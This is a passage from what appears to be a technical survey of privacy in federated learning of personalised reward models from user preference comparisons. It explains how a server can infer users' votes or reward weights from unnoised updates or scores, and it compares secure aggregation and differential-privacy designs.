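The method adds no noise, so the server can learn a lot from what a device returns. For example, a user's only comparison might be the one about necklaces. If they picked the long answer, their device chooses cluster 1, with weights (2, 1), and returns an update in the direction (0.18, −0.09). If they picked the short answer, it chooses cluster 2, with weights (−2, 1), and returns an update in the direction (−0.10, 0.05). The server can work out the vote from either the cluster number or the sign of the update.

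Computing a gradient from more comparisons does not reliably hide the votes. The gradient is a weighted sum of difference vectors, and each weight takes one of two values, depending on the vote. If the server supplied 50 pairs and their difference vectors are linearly independent, which is possible with 1,024 features, the server can recover all 50 votes by solving a system of linear equations. In eight dimensions, it would have to search for a combination of votes that matches the gradient, but it can split the comparisons into two halves with about 34 million combinations each, which a computer can handle easily. Even if the prompts are private, a gradient from a single comparison reveals the direction of its difference vector.

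A user's cluster number is revealing when clusters correspond to recognisable tastes, and repeated choices over many rounds reveal more. Devices could hide both with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of many users' updates. Each device would send $K$ blocks, with its update in the block for its cluster and zeros in the others. Adding noise to every block would then give a formal privacy guarantee, but it would again reduce accuracy most for small clusters.

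Ghosh and colleagues tested their method on images rotated by different angles, with one cluster per angle. On handwritten digits, with 50 images per device, it was 94.2% accurate, compared with 86.7% for one global model and 63.3% for separate local models. Clusters in people's preferences are likely to be much less distinct. The theory also requires the starting models to be close to the true ones. Its error bound for linear regression grows as $1/p$, where $p$ is the smallest cluster's share of users. If the clusters were known in advance, the error would grow only as $1/\sqrt p$. When the smallest cluster has 5% of the users, the two rates differ by a factor of 4.5.

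### Federated learning from preferences

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes the standard way to apply federated learning to preferences, which fits one Bradley–Terry reward model to all users' comparisons without collecting them. This model averages out conflicting preferences, just as a model trained on pooled data does.

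One approach, used by a method called FedBiscuit, is to group users with similar preferences and train a separate model for each group (*Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models*, 2026). *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) explains that these models are binary selectors, which pick the better of two responses. In a similar design from *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), the server trains one or $K$ reward models from users' updates, and each device then fine-tunes one of them on its own data without further communication. This fine-tuning resembles the private fit of $w_i$, but the updates used to train the shared models still need protection.

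Other designs send no reward-model updates. In FedRLHF, which *Federated Agent Optimization* also describes, each user keeps their feedback and reward function, and the server combines only the language models trained on them. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), which concerns models that handle both images and text, keeps a reward model with each participant. When the server requests a score, the participant subtracts their average score and divides by the standard deviation. The participants jointly train a router that selects whose reward model scores each input, and these scores are then used to train a common model.

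Standardising makes scores from different people comparable, but it also removes information about how strong their preferences are. Someone who barely cares about the differences gets the same spread of scores as someone who cares a lot.

Sending only scores does not keep a linear reward model secret. With $r$ known features, $r + 1$ scores for suitably chosen responses determine the weights up to a common scale, so nine queries are enough for an eight-dimensional subspace. Limiting the number of queries would therefore help little, and the scores would also need noise.

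### Limits on access and guarantees of privacy

Keeping data on devices restricts what the server can read directly. Differential privacy restricts what anyone can infer from an output. A design can have either property without the other:

| Design | What the server receives | Formal guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered federated learning (Ghosh and colleagues) | Cluster choice and update | None |
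| Scores on request (*Replacing Parameters with Preferences*) | Standardised scores | None from the standardisation |
| AUP-RLHF (Zhang, Lei and colleagues) | All comparisons | User-level, for choices only |
| Private shared subspace (Snedeker and colleagues) | Gradients without noise | User-level, against other users but not the server |

In the last row, each user's data and weights stay on the device, but the server must still be trustworthy unless the devices use secure aggregation. Each device sends a gradient with respect to $B$, which the server clips before adding noise. This gradient is the product of a sum of feature vectors and the user's weights $w_i$, so a server that receives it without noise can compute the direction of those weights. Jain and colleagues describe their algorithm with all data in one place, and they also suggest cryptographic protocols for it.

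Having few comparisons per person does not protect privacy. For someone with a single comparison, record-level and user-level privacy are equivalent, but without noise an update can fully reveal that one vote.

Removing annotators' identities can make user-level privacy harder to provide, because a developer who cannot tell which comparisons came from the same person cannot limit that person's total influence. Each user's device can solve most of this problem without revealing names by combining the user's comparisons into one update and clipping it. Someone who uses two phones would still count as two users, so their guarantee would be half as strong.
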